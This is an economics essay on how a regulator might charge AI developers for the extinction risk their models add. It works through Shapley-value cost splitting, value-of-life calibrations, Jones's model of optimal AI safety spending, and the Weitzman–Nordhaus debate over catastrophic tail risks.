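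The Cornell economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint in 2026, describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company pursues its own interest and all may end up with the worst outcome. Charging each developer for the probability it adds changes the incentives but doesn't reliably solve the problem. If B holds back, A would earn $60 billion by releasing but owe $83 billion, so A holds back too. If B releases, A owes very little and releases as well. Both outcomes are stable, and developers already in a race are heading for the one in which both release.

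One remedy is to calculate the probability A adds by assuming that B faces the same charge. B could earn at most $60 billion, so it would not release its model, and A's model would add the full one in a million. The same reasoning applies to B, so each would owe $83 billion and neither would release. But the two charges would total $166 billion for $83 billion of harm, which could stop projects worth having. If each developer earned $50 billion even with the other on the market, their joint earnings would exceed the harm by $17 billion, yet neither would release because the charge would exceed its own earnings.

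Splitting the harm by average contribution avoids charging for it twice. The regulator considers every order in which the models could arrive and averages what each one adds, which game theorists call the Shapley value. A's model adds the whole risk when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so A pays half, $41.5 billion, and so does B. The shares always sum to the total harm, so if every developer that releases earns more than its share, their combined earnings exceed the harm. If each would earn $30 billion, neither releases, and if each would earn $50 billion, both can. The split works less well when earnings are unequal. If A would earn $70 billion and B $20 billion, B drops out. A then owes the full $83 billion and drops out too, although together they would have earned more than the harm.

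Splitting the charge also gives each developer an incentive to bring in others. A third equal developer would cut each share to $27.7 billion, saving A $13.8 billion, so A might gain by helping a newcomer enter if it lost less than that in sales.

The rules differ most in what they do for safety. Suppose A improves its model so that it would add only 0.4 chances in a million on its own. With B's model unchanged, the risk from both together stays at one in a million. The charges, in billions of dollars and ignoring the three months, become:

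| How the regulator calculates the charge | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's release taken as given | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49.8 |
| Rival pays too and holds back | 83 | 83 | 33.2 | 83 |
| Average contribution | 41.5 | 41.5 | 16.6 | 66.4 |

If the regulator takes the rival's release as given, A saves nothing by improving its model, and B gets a bill for a model it has not changed. If the regulator assumes that B holds back, A saves $49.8 billion. Under average contribution, A saves $24.9 billion, and the same amount is added to B's bill. A regulator who mainly wants safer models should therefore prefer to assume that rivals pay and hold back. For large increments the choice hardly matters, because half of $83 trillion would deter any developer as surely as the full amount.

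### Would someone else build it?

Both remedies require a regulator with power over both developers. If B is in a country without a charge, it releases anyway, and stopping A delays the release by only the three months. Basu discusses the fear that China could surge ahead if the United States holds back. He wants a global agreement but sees no reason to go at full speed without one, since nuclear restraint took hold only after America lost its monopoly on the bomb. That may be a good reason to fear a rival's progress less, but it doesn't increase the probability that A adds. For a charge to work on foreign rivals, their governments would have to impose one too.

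Among developers under one government, "someone else would build it" is a forecast by a company that saves money if the regulator believes it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the company understands the stakes but is "locked in a race to get there first", International Business Times reports. Irving has told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania. If B depends on copying A's methods, or raises money on the strength of A's success, A's restraint would delay B by much more than three months. But if A's release kept a more dangerous model off the market, A's increment would be negative.

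The regulator can weight the forecast by its confidence in it. If it sees a 90 percent chance that B would follow with an equal model and a 10 percent chance that nobody would, A's mean increment is one in ten million, and A owes $8.3 billion.

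## The charge for people now alive

The charge rate, the price of one added chance in a million of extinction, depends heavily on whom a government counts. If it counts only the 340 million people in the United States, at $10 million each, the rate is

340 million × $10 million ÷ 1 million = $3.4 billion

Counting everyone alive at the same value raises it more than twentyfold, to $83 billion.

A third rate counts everyone but scales V to national income. Between the $107,000 of low-income countries and the $6.4 million of high-income ones, Viscusi and Masterman put the average V at $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries and $1.2 million in upper-middle-income ones. In round numbers, 0.7, 3.3, 2.9 and 1.4 billion people live in the four groups. With people in billions and V in millions of dollars, the extinction loss in quadrillions is

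(0.7 × 0.107) + (3.3 × 0.42) + (2.9 × 1.2) + (1.4 × 6.4) = 13.9

and the charge rate is about $14 billion. The high-income countries have a sixth of the people and account for almost two-thirds of the total.

Those group averages are about a decade old, but newer figures for output give nearly the same answer. If V is the same multiple of income everywhere, the world's loss exceeds America's by the ratio of world output to American output. The International Monetary Fund's projections for 2026, which Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* charts, are $123.6 trillion for the world and $31.8 trillion for the United States:

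$3.4 billion × 123.6 ÷ 31.8 = $13.2 billion

The charge grows in proportion to the added probability:

| Added probability of extinction | Expected deaths worldwide | Americans only | World, income-scaled | World, $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $3.4 million | $14 million | $83 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 830 | $340 million | $1.4 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | $3.4 billion | $14 billion | $83 billion |
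| 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 | $34 billion | $140 billion | $830 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 830,000 | $340 billion | $1.4 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | $3.4 trillion | $14 trillion | $83 trillion |
| 1% | 83 million | $34 trillion | $140 trillion | $830 trillion |

The $830 trillion in the last row is nearly seven times the world's yearly output. The American figure, $34 trillion, is slightly more than the United States produces in a year. The sums are so large compared with yearly output partly because V covers the decades a person has left.

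The rate depends much more on whose lives are counted than on whether an official value replaces the round $10 million per life. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, the rate is $118 billion for everyone alive and $4.8 billion for Americans. At EPA's $10.7 million, the rates are $89 billion and $3.6 billion.

### Whose lives count

American agencies usually count a rule's effects only on people in the United States. This is sensible when Americans bear most of the cost, because officials want to know whether the benefits to them justify it. That reason is much weaker for a charge on extinction risk, because the developer pays and 96 percent of the people it endangers live in other countries. A charge of $3.4 billion would let the developer ignore the harm to all of them, which defeats the purpose of a Pigouvian charge.

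Other governments could charge for the rest. If each billed the developer for its own citizens at its own V, the bills would add up to about $14 billion. A country with a large market could shut out a developer that refused to pay, but most countries have no such leverage, so their share would go uncollected unless the developer's own government collected it.

There is a precedent for counting harm to foreigners. Under President Biden, the social cost of carbon, the American government's estimate of the harm done by carbon dioxide emissions, included harm to people abroad. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this changes the balance of costs and benefits for power-plant rules, fuel-efficiency standards and climate agreements. It now looks fragile as a legal precedent, because EPA has recently repealed climate rules. But the argument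 behind it applies at least as well to extinction, since carbon dioxide emitted in one country does some of its damage in others, and a fatal AI system would kill people everywhere, wherever it was developed.

A government that cares only about its own citizens may also want its charge to count lives worldwide, if other governments do the same. Chinese developers put Americans at risk too, and a Chinese charge that left Americans out would do little to protect them. The US government could hardly ask China to count American lives while its own charge ignored Chinese ones.

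### A test that counts only Americans

Even without foreigners, the sums can justify a great deal of spending. Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they judge that the programme would cut the probability of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. The rest is multiplication:

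Lives saved: 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500

Value now: 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

Value if the benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7 percent a year: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The $7 million is the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. The programme would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes. About 80 percent of the years of life it saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. (Shulman and Thornley want a case that voters would accept, which they think an appeal to the far future could not provide.)

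For a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, the American column of the table gives $3.4 trillion, about five times the paper's $646 billion. The paper's figure is lower because up to four-ninths of humanity survives the catastrophe it considers, it values a life at $7 million instead of $10 million, and it discounts over ten years at 7 percent a year, which cuts the result roughly in half.

These assumptions are deliberately harsh. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With that figure, a V of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than twenty times the cost. They also try a much lower value used in medicine, $100,000 per year of life, which gives a benefit of $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000 per year, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the programme as a whole would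 not be worth its cost, though they believe many of its parts still would be.

The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. However, the programme would break even at 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the 1.85 percent risk that they derive for the decade from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the century.

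Of the roughly $320 billion of spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion would go on defences against pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. On the same terms, the AI work would be worth $10 billion if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe by about 15 in a million. That seems a low threshold, but they give no separate estimate of what the AI work would achieve.

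### Jones's model

Jones does estimate how much to spend on AI risk alone. (He is on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, but he wrote the paper before the move, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.) He began with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States gave up almost 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to limit it. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

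Jones gives this comparison little weight, because the pandemic was short and he sees little sign that 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that society would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid Covid altogether, on their early assumption of 0.44 percent mortality. The comparison also counts the 0.3 percent who died despite the lost output, but leaves out how many others the sacrifice saved.

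The model itself describes a typical person who has an income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period, humanity dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × W, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the well-being from consumption now, W is the well-being of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β shrinks W a little because it comes later. At the best choice, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety makes no difference:

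u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × W

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the drop in risk that the dollar buys, times what extinction would take away. Dividing both sides by u′(c) turns the well-being at stake into money, namely the value of a life. If that is $10 million, the condition becomes

−δ′(x) = 1 ÷ $10 million

as the economist Danial Lashkari shows in his discussion slides on the paper. People should go on spending until another dollar from each of them would lower the risk by less than one in ten million.

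To get a number out of this, Jones has to say how fast the risk falls. He assumes that it starts at 1 percent, that money can never remove more than half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which takes the total from 1 percent to 0.75. If society spends a share s of GDP each year for ten years, it spends 10s years of GDP in all, so the remaining risk is

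δ = 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−10s)

He values a life at 180 years of consumption today. After ten years the typical person has 30 years left instead of 40, and discounting takes off a little more, which leaves about 122. With these figures the condition for the best s is

2^(10s) = 4.2 × (1 − s)²

The 4.2 is the removable risk (0.5 percent) multiplied by the 122 and by 6.9, which measures how fast spending works. The factor (1 − s)² accounts for the fact that giving up a dollar hurts more as consumption falls. Both sides equal about 3 when s is 0.158, or 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Spending at that rate for ten years uses 1.58 years of GDP, removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67 percent chance of extinction.

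This is far above the 1.8 percent that Jones gets from his quick formula with low inputs. Most of the gap comes from η, the effectiveness of spending, which is 0.01 in the quick formula and 0.275 at the optimum of the full model. Lashkari's slides have two question marks beside the 0.01.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random ones. He drew the starting risk from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the length of the dangerous period from 5 to 20 years. He also varied how well spending works. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs at zero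 fell to 12.8 percent.

The share of runs with no spending, one third, depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that safety spending is useless. The 8.1 percent average is not quite a recommendation either, because a government has to set one budget without knowing which run matches reality, and the best single budget need not equal the average of 10 million budgets that each suit known conditions. Jones himself claims less in his conference slides, where he calls $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, straightforward to justify. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

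### Why the charge does not depend on what safety work achieves

Jones's condition and the charge contain the same price. At $83 billion for one chance in a million, one in ten million costs $8.3 billion, which is a dollar for each person alive. Jones needs a second piece of information, how much safety society can buy at that price. The charge does not, as the results of changing his inputs one at a time show:

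| Change to Jones's inputs | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Charge for one added chance in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $83 billion |
| Starting risk 0.5% | 8.3% | $83 billion |
| Starting risk 2% | 23.2% | $83 billion |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | $83 billion |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | $83 billion |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% | $83 billion |
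| Each life worth $5 million | 8.3% | $41.5 billion |
| Each life worth $15 million | 20.2% | $124.5 billion |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | $249 billion |

The charge changes only in the last three rows, where the extinction loss changes. Jones assumes a future generation as large as the present population and gives each of its members twice the value of a person alive now, which triples the loss. Spending changes in every row. It is lower when money is ineffective at reducing risk, because there is less risk reduction to buy, but also when money is very effective, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the possible reduction.

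The contrast is sharpest when the best amount to spend on safety is zero. This happens in Jones's model when the 4.2 falls below 1, for instance if money is only a fifth as effective or the starting risk is 0.1 percent, because even the first dollar would then achieve too little. A developer responsible for that whole 0.1 percent would still owe $83 trillion. It could avoid the charge by not building the system, but Jones leaves out this option because he takes the development of AI as given.

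### Objections to the calibration

No data support Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable risk. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that money can buy much safety at present, because the only known method is to slow AI down dramatically. He thinks this will not happen because AI is worth too much. Lashkari questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. He adds that all American investment in AI is about 1 percent of GDP. A safety budget of 15.8 percent of GDP would be about $5 trillion a year, far more than researchers could use.

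Spending to reduce AI risk can include the income people forgo by slowing AI down, as well as research grants. The Covid comparison likewise counts the output that society gave up. Jones lists slowing down among the possible strategies, but applying his model to it requires an estimate of how much risk a slower pace removes, and he has none.

Spending could also do harm. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude) says that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. In Jones's formula, more money never raises the risk. If the accusations are even partly right, the choice of projects matters as much as the size of the budget.

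*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a different model, which avoids the question by assuming that the money works. It calculates what share of consumption a planner would give up every year, for ever, to make a good outcome from AI certain. This share is at least 10 percent, even with risk estimates as low as those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Because it is the value of complete safety, it is more than anyone should pay for a programme that might fail.

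Lashkari also doubts the 1 percent starting risk. He lists biases that may distort the expert surveys and quotes critics who consider the AI Impacts questions slanted towards alarm. Jones's 1 percent is already a fifth of the 5 percent median in the 2023 survey, and in his model a 0.5 percent risk still justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP. At a risk of 0.1 percent, however, the model's right budget is zero, even with its other assumptions unchanged.

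Lashkari also suggests two changes to the method. People who dislike unknown odds might plan for the worst plausible probability instead of the average one, which would raise the charge by an amount that depends on what counts as plausible. A government that expects to learn more about the danger should let its policy change as it learns. This is easier with a charge than with a ten-year budget, because a regulator can revise its estimate before each training run.

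Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, raises the problem of who would pay. Someone who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that makes extinction less likely, however, protects every other country equally, including those that contribute nothing. Jones does not specify whose GDP he means, and the choice greatly affects the result. Suppose that removing half of the removable risk takes a year of world output, and that the United States, which produces about a quarter of that output, acts alone and counts only benefits to Americans. The best share to spend in his model then drops from 15.8 percent of American GDP to about 2 percent. If other countries had already removed a tenth of the removable risk, the best share would be zero.

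This is a serious objection to 15.8 percent as advice to one government, though 2 percent of American GDP is still more than $600 billion a year. It is a weaker objection to a charge, which costs the country only what it loses when its developers hold back. That loss may be large, and Chevalier expects some other countries to take advantage if the United States restrains its developers.

She also tests Jones's $10 million against what the United States has actually spent to reduce the extinction risk from asteroids. By her rough estimate, the chance of an asteroid fatal to the country or a substantial part of it is 2.4 in a million each year, and NASA's work since 2015 has halved that. Over ten years, the reduction is 12 in a million, or about 4,100 expected deaths avoided among 340 million Americans. The work cost about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per expected death avoided. Jones's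 figure for someone with 30 years left to live is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

A low cost per life saved may only mean that the protection was cheap. Chevalier addresses this by assuming that more money would have bought more safety at the same price, but she admits that returns may diminish. The government's delay is better evidence that it undervalued the protection. Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find and track at least 90 percent of the larger near-Earth objects, then left the project largely unfunded. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began only ten years later.

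Chevalier sees two possible explanations. People may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, which would leave politicians under little pressure to spend. In that case V still holds, and the low spending is a mistake. Or people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. If so, $83 quadrillion overstates the loss, and every worldwide charge calculated at $10 million a life is too high.

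## Whether these values hold when everyone may die

The extinction loss of $83 quadrillion comes from extrapolating from what people pay to avoid small risks to their own lives to the certain death of 8.3 billion people. This works only if a person's payment grows in proportion to the risk, so that avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 10,000 times as much as avoiding a one-in-a-million chance. A death must also count the same whether one person dies or everybody does, and the total must be an amount that people could pay.

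People clearly could not pay $83 quadrillion, which is about 670 years of world output. The American part, $3.4 quadrillion, is 107 years of American output. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, explain that V is a local measure, valid only for small changes in risk. It may be far below what people would pay to escape certain death, and adding it up over a whole population may not give a meaningful total. They still use V for pandemics, because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. The same reasoning can justify using V for AI as long as the added risk is small.

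### Large risks

To see how small it has to be, one needs a formula for well-being. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, written two years before his paper on safety spending, uses several, of which this is the simplest:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Here c is a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of the American average, about $40,000, and death counts as zero well-being. An average American has c = 1 and a well-being of 6. For that person, 1 percent more consumption adds about 0.01 to well-being, so a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, or $240,000. Jones chose the 7 to produce this ratio, because a V of $10 million spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year.

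Suppose that she faces a single risk δ of dying now, and can remove it by giving up a share w of her consumption in every later year. The most she would give up leaves her exactly as well off as if she had taken the risk:

7 − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − δ) × 6

Solving for w gives

w = 6δ ÷ (1 + 6δ)

When δ is tiny, the denominator is almost 1 and she pays about 6δ, in proportion to the risk. At a risk of 1 percent she pays 5.7 percent of her consumption, close to the 6 percent she would pay under the proportional rule. At a risk of 10 percent she pays 37.5 percent instead of 60 percent. To escape certain death she pays 86 percent, whereas the proportional rule would give 600 percent, which is more than she has.

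N × V, the population times V, is therefore the slope at which the harm grows as the probability of extinction rises from zero. The charge rate of $83 billion applies this slope to small probabilities, where it is valid. The $83 quadrillion extends it to a probability of one, which is outside that range, so the figure is only a step in the calculation and not a price for humanity.

This barely affects the charges worked out so far. For an added risk of one in a million, the proportional rule overstates her payment by six parts in a million. The error is 0.6 percent for an added risk of a tenth of a percentage point and 6 percent for a full point, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty about V.

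The formula for well-being also matters little for small risks and a great deal for large ones. Jones tries one in which extra money loses its value more slowly (6 + log c) and one in which it loses value faster (6.5 − 1/(2c²)). Both make a year of life worth six times consumption for the average American. At a risk of 1 percent, the woman would pay 5.8 percent of her consumption under the first formula and 5.5 percent under the second. At a risk of 10 percent, she would pay 45 or 33 percent, and to escape certain death, 99.8 or 72 percent. Wages and surveys give some evidence about the slope, but no one has data that would show which figure is right for certain death.

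All of this describes people with American incomes. In the simplest formula, well-being falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone poorer would be no worse off dead. Several billion people live on less and plainly want to go on living. Jones notes the economist Sherwin Rosen's argument that a year of life should never be worth less than a year's consumption, because people would give up what they consume in order to be alive to consume it. The formula breaks that rule for consumption below about $11,400 a year, so it should not be used to value lives in poor countries.

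### Payment and compensation

Nobody asks the people at risk to buy their safety from an AI developer. The developer imposes the risk, so a closer measure of the harm is the compensation people would need in order to accept it willingly. If the woman receives an extra share a of her consumption every year, she accepts when

(1 − δ) × (7 − 1/(1 + a)) = 6

which gives

a = 6δ ÷ (1 − 7δ)

| Risk of death | Proportional rule | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
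|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.596% | 0.604% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 14% | 84% | 46% | 4,200% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | No amount is enough |
| 100% | 600% | 86% | No amount is enough |

The last column rises steeply because her well-being can never exceed 7, however rich she becomes. At a risk of one in seven, even unlimited wealth would only return her expected well-being to its starting level of 6, and at higher risks no amount of money would compensate her.

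The highest acceptable risk depends on how much people would have had anyway. In Jones's fuller model, incomes already grow by 2 percent a year, so unlimited wealth is a smaller improvement and the highest acceptable risk is 7.1 percent. It falls to 2.6 percent with the formula in which extra money loses its value faster as people get richer. With the logarithmic formula, well-being has no ceiling, so people would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use formulas with a ceiling.

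The same difference appears when the rewards are smaller. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use. With the logarithm, the best plan is to run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of ending humanity. With the simplest formula, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the best plan under both formulas is not to start.

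Longer life compensates people better than money does, because extra years do not lose their value the way extra dollars do. In Jones's model, halving ordinary death rates doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If AI also did this, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 7.1 percent to about 30 percent.

For a charge on one developer, what people would pay to avoid the risk and what they would need as compensation for accepting it are nearly the same. At a risk of one in a thousand, they differ by little more than 1 percent. The choice between the two measures matters for very large risks. People could pay only a limited amount for protection against such risks, but that limit reflects their wealth and doesn't make the harm any smaller. Their inability to raise $83 quadrillion is therefore a weak objection to charging a developer at the $83 billion rate. But if no compensation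 is enough, no charge can equal the harm, and a government that takes the model seriously would have to forbid the activity.

### One shared risk or many separate ones

A hypothetical machine gives each of the world's 8.3 billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, so it almost certainly kills about 8,300 people. A second machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and otherwise does nothing. Each person runs the same risk with either machine and would pay the same $10 to have it switched off, so N × V gives $83 billion for both.

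Jones's model makes the same assumption, which he lists among its omissions. It treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases. He adds that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that acting on this feeling could mean accepting less risk.

Economists call the feeling catastrophe aversion. One way to express it is to let the badness of n deaths grow a little faster than n, for instance as n to the power 1.1. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everyone is then about four times as bad as 8,300 separate deaths. If the separate deaths cost $83 billion, the charge rate for extinction rises to about $330 billion. With a power of 0.9, the shared risk is only a quarter as bad and the rate falls to $21 billion. The data on V don't favour either power, because wages and surveys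 concern people dying one at a time.

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, showed in 1980 that a concern for fairness can lead to a power below 1. Suppose an official must choose between letting one particular person die and tossing a separate coin for each of two people, who die on tails. One death is expected either way, and most people would think the coins fairer. But the coins bring a one in four chance that both people die and an equal chance that nobody dies. An official who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths and still prefers the coins is accepting the risk of two deaths in return for the chance of none, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

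Keeney's result is less relevant to the two machines, because both spread the risk equally beforehand. They differ in fairness only afterwards, when the first has killed some people and spared the rest, while the second has treated everyone alike. Anyone who wants a charge below $83 billion on grounds of fairness must count this equal treatment in favour of extinction, or make a similar claim, which would be strange.

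There is no agreed alternative to simple addition. Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the subject in 2017 and found no settled public preference for scattered deaths over catastrophes. Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber applied catastrophe aversion to extinction in 2008 and found that it can justify giving less weight to later generations. This holds even for a planner who regards all generations as equals, because each further generation matters less to such a planner once many have lived. Catastrophe aversion can therefore raise the part of the charge that reflects people alive now and lower the part that depends on their descendants.

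### Heirs and mourners

When one person dies, others survive, and V may already partly reflect this. Martin and Pindyck allow a dead person's well-being to differ from zero because people leave money to their children. A mother whose house will go to her children loses less by dying than she would if they died with her, so she will pay a little less for her own safety. If leaving them the house makes up for a tenth of what she would otherwise lose, V captures only nine-tenths of her loss in an extinction, and her part of the charge should be 11 percent higher. No correction is needed for people with no one to provide for.

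Extinction would leave no one to grieve, but that is no reason to lower a V estimated from wages. Such a V measures the extra pay workers demand for risks to their own lives, and it does not include their friends' grief. A government that had added a sum for bereavement to its road-safety figure would have to subtract it before pricing extinction.

Adding what parents would pay to protect their children would involve a lot of double counting, because N × V already includes a full V for each child.

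Survivors also rebuild. The influenza of 1918 and 1919 killed 4 to 5 percent of the population of Europe and the United States, yet Martin and Pindyck report that it had little effect on output or survivors' consumption, so the deaths were nearly all of the loss. After extinction, nobody is left to rebuild or have children, so the loss also includes everyone who would have been born later, whom N × V does not count.

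The theory therefore gives little support to Chevalier's suggestion that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. For the people now alive, accounting for heirs raises the figure slightly, and accounting for mourners doesn't change it. Only the argument from fairness lowers it, and that argument is weak here.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far the possible outcomes have been known, even if their probabilities have not. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, asked what happens when nobody knows how fast the probability falls as outcomes get worse. His example was climate change, but *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) also lists "runaway computer systems" among the half-dozen or so disasters that might be comparable.

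In his model, people consume 1 now and an uncertain amount C in the future. He asks how much they would give up now for one extra unit in the future, whatever C turns out to be. If money loses value as consumption rises, as in the simplest formula above, the extra unit is worth 1/C². That is 4 if consumption has halved, 100 if it has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 if it has fallen to a hundredth. The amount people would give up now is the average of these values, weighted by probability.

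If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve whose width people know, the probability of a collapse shrinks faster than 1/C² grows as collapses become more severe, and the average is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of past observations. Accounting for that uncertainty gives the distribution a fat tail, so probabilities fall much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

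Suppose that the probability falls with the tenth power of the size of the collapse, measured by the logarithm of C. Going from a tenth of present consumption to a hundredth makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely and an extra unit of consumption 100 times more valuable, so the worse outcome adds less to the average. Going from a hundredth to a thousandth again makes an extra unit 100 times more valuable, but the outcome becomes only 58 times less likely, so it adds more. The next step makes the outcome only 18 times less likely. Each worse outcome continues to add more than the one before, and the average grows without limit. More data would postpone the point where this starts but never remove it. Weitzman called the result a dismal theorem.

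To get a finite answer he sets a floor, D, below which people die. He derives it from a number λ that works like V: the rate at which people demand extra consumption for a small added risk of death. With the simplest formula,

D = 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

Jones's figure of six puts the floor at one-seventh of present consumption, the level at which well-being reached zero in the example above. Weitzman uses about 100 for an individual life, which puts the floor near one-hundredth. He thinks λ should stand for something like "the value of statistical civilization as we know it", which might make it 1,000 or more.

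An extra unit at the floor is worth about 10,000 at λ = 100 and about a million at λ = 1,000. If the chance of ending up at the floor is 1 in 100,000, that outcome adds 0.1 to the average at the lower λ and 10 at the higher one. The policy then depends mainly on λ, which no one knows how to measure.

### Nordhaus's asteroid

William Nordhaus of Yale replied that the theorem holds only under unusual conditions. The tail must be fat, and the loss from falling consumption must also grow fast enough to make the expected loss infinite. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) gives a simplified version in which the probability of consumption near c is proportional to cᵏ for small c, and well-being falls towards minus infinity like −1/c^(γ − 1). The expected loss is finite whenever γ is less than k + 2. For example, it is finite with γ = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite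 with γ = 3.5 and k = 1. Nordhaus also examined historical collapses in consumption and concluded that their tail is not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

Nordhaus's better-known objection imagines an asteroid whose impact would reduce consumption to zero, and which the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend the money however unlikely the impact is, even at a probability of 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Societies do not behave like that, and Nordhaus suggests treating such an outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad, as health economists do with individual deaths.

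Under N × V, the loss from extinction is $83 quadrillion, so removing a 1 in 10 billion chance of it is worth $8.3 million, and removing a chance of 10⁻²⁰ is worth less than a tenth of a cent. Spending $10 trillion makes sense only if it removes a chance of more than about 120 in a million. A charge calculated this way is always finite, because a probability cannot exceed one, however unsure the regulator is about it.

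In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) concedes that nobody would pay all of output to avoid a disaster, and he had already set a floor on consumption himself. But he argues that whatever assumption rules out an infinite answer also determines the finite one, so an analyst who chooses a different floor or cuts off the tail elsewhere may reach a very different policy. He seems right about this, and Nordhaus agrees that tail events can be extremely important even where the theorem fails.

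For the charge, this warning applies more to L than to the probability. Suppose a regulator is 99 percent confident that the loss from extinction is N × V, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is a thousand times as large, because civilisation has a value beyond the lives of its present members. The average loss is then about eleven times N × V, and the rate rises from $83 billion to about $910 billion, nearly all of it because of a view that the regulator thinks is probably wrong.

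Weitzman would not worry much about the asteroid, because astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put narrow limits on the danger. There is no comparable record for AI. Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's theorem does not include policy. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they are no reason to prefer one policy to another, however bad they are. This problem doesn't apply to a charge on an AI developer, because the charge covers only the probability of extinction that the developer adds and could avoid adding.

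### Several catastrophes at once

A government that wants to prevent extinction by AI may also want to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting catastrophes*, show that comparing costs and benefits separately for each danger can lead to the wrong decision, even when the dangers are unrelated.

To see why, suppose the woman in the earlier example faces two independent risks of death, each of 10 percent, and can remove each for 30 percent of her consumption. She would pay up to 37.5 percent to remove either one alone, so each is worth buying on its own. But removing both would cost 60 percent, and she would pay at most 53 percent. Her expected well-being is 4.86 if she does nothing, 5.01 if she removes one risk and 4.5 if she removes both. Buying both is worse than buying neither because paying for the first leaves her with so much less to consume that paying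 for the second lowers her well-being far more.

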